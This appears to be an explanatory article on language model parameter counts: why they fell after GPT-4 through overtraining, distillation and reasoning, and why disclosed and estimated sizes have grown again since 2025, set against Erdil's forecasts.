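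*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation helps most when the compute for training the small model is limited. With enough compute, ordinary training catches up, though it needs more compute to do so when the small model is larger. If the compute used to train the large model is also counted, ordinary training always gives the better result. Distillation therefore makes most sense for a company that already has a large model or wants one for other purposes. Such a company can sell the smaller model and keep the larger one private, and the sizes of its public models then understate the size of the largest model it has trained.

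Erdil inferred that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both "likely been distilled down from larger models", but he cited no disclosure by OpenAI or Anthropic. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, proposes that distillation is the main reason inference of a given quality has become about three times cheaper each year. Its author disclaims expertise in the subject and offers no direct evidence from closed models.

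DeepSeek-V3 is a documented but somewhat different case. After V3's main training, DeepSeek improved its reasoning using one of the company's R1 models, which write out long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek aimed to transfer a skill and didn't present R1 as a larger model that V3 was meant to replace.

### Reasoning and synthetic data

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and users typically see only part of that text. Erdil gives the example of a model that produces ten reasoning tokens for every token it shows. A 300-token answer then requires 3,300 tokens, which take a minute to generate at 55 tokens per second and 22 seconds at 150. Reasoning also means that overtraining breaks even after fewer visible tokens. With eleven tokens generated for each visible one, the 35-billion-parameter model in the earlier example breaks even after about 230 billion visible tokens,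 ignoring the users' input.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, optimized model size, training tokens and inference together. They let a model attempt each problem k times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. An attempt takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the parameter count, so a smaller model gets more attempts for the same compute. For example, a small model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 75% chance of solving a problem in 27 independent attempts, while a larger model that succeeds 15% of the time has a 28% chance in two.

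The experiments used 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. With equal training and inference budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter solved 49.9% of the problems, while a 455-million-parameter model solved 27.3%. After fine-tuning, the best ratio was somewhat lower but still above 20, and the overtrained models did better on all three tasks tested.

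These experiments are good evidence that repeated sampling favours small models when a developer can check the answers, for example by running a program against tests. They are weaker evidence about frontier models. All the models tested had fewer than 1 billion parameters, many scores were very low, and a user who can't tell which of 27 answers is correct gains much less. The experiments also used separate short attempts, while reasoning models usually write one long chain in which early mistakes can carry over.

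Erdil argued that reasoning models had led companies such as OpenAI to shrink their models more aggressively. The timing makes this uncertain for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, four months before its first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI may have made GPT-4o smaller in preparation for reasoning models, but demand for a fast and cheap chatbot would have been enough reason to do so.

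Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, gives developers another way to spend compute without adding parameters. If a model with 400 billion active parameters writes the training text for a dense model with 70 billion, each token takes about 800 billion operations to write and 420 billion to train on. The total is almost three times the compute of training alone, and it rises to about 20 times if the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text. The small model can therefore benefit from much more compute while keeping the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Training on text from a larger model is also the simplest form of distillation, so synthetic data and distillation overlap as causes of smaller models. Erdil described growing interest in synthetic data among AI companies but gave no figures for how much any of them used it.

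### How much each cause explains

The disclosed figures allow a rough breakdown of the 7.7-fold drop from PaLM's 540 billion parameters to Llama 3 70B. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected scaling law puts the best size for PaLM's compute at 145 billion parameters, 3.7 times smaller than PaLM. Llama 3 70B used about 2.5 times as much compute, which raises the best size to about 230 billion. Meta then chose a model 3.3 times smaller than that and overtrained it. If the best ratio is 40 tokens per parameter, close to what Meta found for its own data at a larger scale, the correction accounts for a factor of 5.3 and overtraining for 2.3. Together, the correction and overtraining account for the whole drop in size, but some of the improvement in quality probably came from better training text and methods.

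No such breakdown is possible for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because OpenAI has disclosed neither their sizes nor their training data. Overtraining is the most likely cause of any decline, since OpenAI had at least as much reason as Meta to save on inference. But it probably can't explain an eightfold decline by itself. By the refitted formula, a dense model can't match a compute-optimal one more than about seven times its size, however much text it is trained on, and GPT-4o was at least as capable as the original GPT-4. If GPT-4o was one-eighth the size of GPT-4, then either GPT-4 was still too large for its compute, or distillation, better data or better training methods made up the difference. Alternatively, the decline may have been smaller than Erdil estimated, as the factual-recall scores suggest.

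## What pushes model sizes back up

In the article that estimated the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Erdil also predicted that the decline would end. He saw about an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also thought it about 60% likely that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

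### Erdil's reasons

Two causes of the decline were unlikely to repeat. Developers had already corrected the scaling law, and Erdil doubted that demand would again rise as fast as it did after GPT-4's release. Reasoning and synthetic data could still shrink models, because not every company had fully adopted them. But he expected very small models to reach a limit even with excellent training data.

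Erdil also expected better chips to favour larger models. As inference gets cheaper, a developer can use more computation for each request. A small model does better when computation is limited, but he expected a larger one to gain more from extra computation, because a small model may lose coherence over a long context or miss the patterns that a hard problem depends on.

This can be reconciled with the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, in which small models won by making many attempts, because extra attempts help only if each has a reasonable chance of success. A model that succeeds 0.01% of the time has only about a 0.3% chance of solving the problem in 27 attempts.

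Cost still limits size. Erdil estimated that 2024 chips could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters at $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer preceded by 10,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $33 and take 9 to 18 minutes. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer, but called this speculation.

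### The memory of linked chips

Some outside analysts argue that hardware memory held model sizes down until about 2025. Data centres connect chips in groups, and chips exchange data much faster within a group than between groups. A group serves a model most efficiently when its memory can hold both the parameters and the intermediate results for every token of every request in progress. These results can take up gigabytes per request. The table shows how many parameters fit if half of a group's memory is available for them.

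| Group of chips | Memory | Parameters at one byte each | Parameters at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia server with eight chips | 0.64–1.44 TB | 0.32–0.72 trillion | 0.64–1.44 trillion |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB | 3 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Nvidia NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 14–20 TB | 7–10 trillion | 14–20 trillion |
| Google Ironwood (256 chips) | 49 TB | 24.5 trillion | 49 trillion |

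A company can split a larger model across several servers, each holding some of the layers, but each token then has to pass through the servers one at a time. At one byte per parameter, GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters would need four servers with eight H200s each. Each server reads its share of the parameters at 38.4 terabytes per second, so reading them all would take 47 milliseconds per token and limit each user to about 21 tokens per second. The first NVL72 racks read 576 terabytes per second and would take only 3 milliseconds.

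The memory limit could also help explain why models shrank. At the sizes Erdil estimated, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would each fit on a single eight-chip server. Meta stored each parameter of Llama 3.1 405B in one byte so that the model could run on one such server. But demand for fast, cheap chatbots would have pushed companies towards similar sizes anyway, so the fact that these models fit is weak evidence that the memory limit influenced their size.

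Models can also exceed the limit, as GPT-4 reportedly did in 2023. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes spreading the experts over 320 chips in 40 servers, which works well for a provider with enough users and a fast network. Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K3 to work with four-bit parameters. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters therefore take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the largest eight-chip server but only a tenth of the smallest NVL72 rack.

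More memory makes a large model cheaper to serve, but the developer still needs enough text to train it. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that when developers repeat training data, mixture-of-experts models overfit more, meaning they learn the particular text at the expense of general patterns. The largest model in its experiments had only 8.5 billion total parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain.

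### Storing facts

The need to store facts also favours larger models, unless newer ones can fit more facts into the same number of parameters. Li used the recall test to find out whether they do. The analysis covers 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and fits this formula to their scores:

score = a + b × log₁₀(N) + c × months

Here N is the number of parameters, and c is the monthly improvement among models of the same size. The estimate of c was 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there was no clear improvement.

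With size held constant, open-weight models improved much faster on reasoning tests than on factual recall. They gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.6 points on MMLU. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, they gained only 0.03 points a month, although Li had scores for just ten models.

The two researchers who found the errors in Li's first version tried to overturn this result and couldn't. They controlled for the developer and the model family, left out the open-weight models that Li had used to sort the questions, and tested both ways of handling negative scores. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every case.

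At the top of Li's interval, a model could still match the factual recall of a year-old model 1.8 times its size. But the data rule out anything like the "densing law", other researchers' claim that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. For factual recall, that rate would let a model match a year-old one about eleven times its size.

A developer that wants a model to recall many more obscure facts needs more total parameters, which a mixture-of-experts design can add without more computation per token. The most useful models could still be small, because a model with a search tool can look up facts such as when a town was founded, and most users rarely need such facts. But searching takes time, and a model that knows little about a subject may search for the wrong thing or fail to notice a bad result.

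A model can match another at reasoning but be worse at recalling facts. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on an index of many benchmarks, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5, and cost about a quarter less per task, but had worse factual knowledge. We would expect this pattern if Opus 5 were a smaller model with better training. However, Anthropic has not disclosed either model's size, and differences in training data could also explain the results.

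### Disclosed sizes since 2025

Open-weight models provide the clearest evidence of renewed growth.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| A.X K2 (August 2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |

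Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). By the 6ND formula, training took 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than for DeepSeek-V3, although Kimi K2 stores about 50% more parameters. The Korean developers of A.X K2 also increased total parameters, raising the number of experts from 192 in the previous version to 256 while keeping active parameters at 33 billion (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

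Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many total parameters as Kimi K2 and more than three times as many active ones, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Its total exceeds DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion and GPT-4's reported size, but its active count is less than a fifth of PaLM's. Moonshot AI described it as the first open model of that size.

According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot built a larger model because it expected gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, to reach a ceiling unless the underlying models grew too. Developers of open models had kept improving reinforcement learning while their models stayed near 1 trillion parameters.

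The most specific figures for closed models come from Elon Musk, who owns the company that develops Grok. At an investment conference in November 2025, he said Grok 5 was planned to have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for each of the earlier models. The recall test's estimate for both is about 2 trillion, but its interval includes 3 trillion.

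In April 2026, Musk said the company was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but didn't say which would become Grok 5. The company had planned to release Grok 5 in early 2026 but hadn't by 7 December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Meanwhile, it competed on price. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Grok 4.5 cost $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

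### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model yet, but did not disclose its size. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 2.5 times as much as the original GPT-4. GPT-5 followed in August at $1.25 and $10.

Researchers at Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. In their account, reinforcement learning had become a cheaper way to improve a model than further training on text. OpenAI could apply it quickly to a smaller model, but would have needed more time and preparation for one as large as GPT-4.5. The researchers expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

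GPT-5's price suggests that it has far fewer active parameters than GPT-4. The input price is a better guide than the output price because prompt processing speed depends mainly on arithmetic, and so on active parameters. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, costs $3 per million input tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. If OpenAI charged the same per active parameter, GPT-5 would have about 43 billion, compared with a rumoured 280 billion for GPT-4. Different markups and chips could easily change the result by a factor of two or more.

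Estimates based on factual recall give a much larger total. Li's revised estimate for GPT-5 is 2.0 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. The two researchers who corrected the first version estimated 1.3 trillion, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.6 trillion.

The evidence from price and recall is compatible if GPT-5 is very sparse. With 43 billion active parameters and the same share of its parameters active as Kimi K3, it would have about 1.2 trillion in total, which is within both recall intervals. GPT-5 could therefore have far fewer active parameters than GPT-4 but a similar total.

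### How the forecasts have fared

Erdil's first forecast is about total parameters. The table compares the main candidates with GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. Claude Opus 4.1 stands in for the Claude 4 generation because Anthropic made it by further training Opus 4.

| Model | Evidence of total size | Larger than GPT-4? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's largest model at its release | very probably |
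| Grok 3 | 3 trillion, from Musk's statement | yes, if he is right |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion by recall (0.9–9.6 trillion) | probably |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 or 1.3 trillion by recall | about as likely as not |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.8 trillion by recall (0.3–2.7 trillion) | doubtful, though refusals may lower the estimate |

The forecast was probably right, but outsiders can't confirm it while three of the five sizes are estimated from the recall test. The forecast looks more accurate if GPT-4's size is estimated from that test too. GPT-5 scored 76.5% and GPT-4 scored 68.6%, which implies that GPT-5 is about three times as large (interval 0.6 to 16). By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.1 is about 1.4 times as large as GPT-4.

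The second forecast, which runs until about 2028, is for tenfold growth in three years. That is about 2.2-fold a year, and growth so far has been at least that fast. The largest Kimi model grew 2.8-fold in a year. Li's estimates rise from 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5 to 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, released less than a year later, although the error in each estimate is larger than the difference between them. If Musk's company releases its 10-trillion-parameter model, the largest Grok will have grown 3.3-fold since Grok 3.

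Memory is unlikely to stop this growth, since Nvidia's planned successor to its current racks should hold about 110 terabytes, and half of that is enough for 55 trillion one-byte parameters. The cost of training and serving such models and the supply of new text are more likely to keep growth below tenfold. On this evidence, Erdil's 60% now looks somewhat too high.
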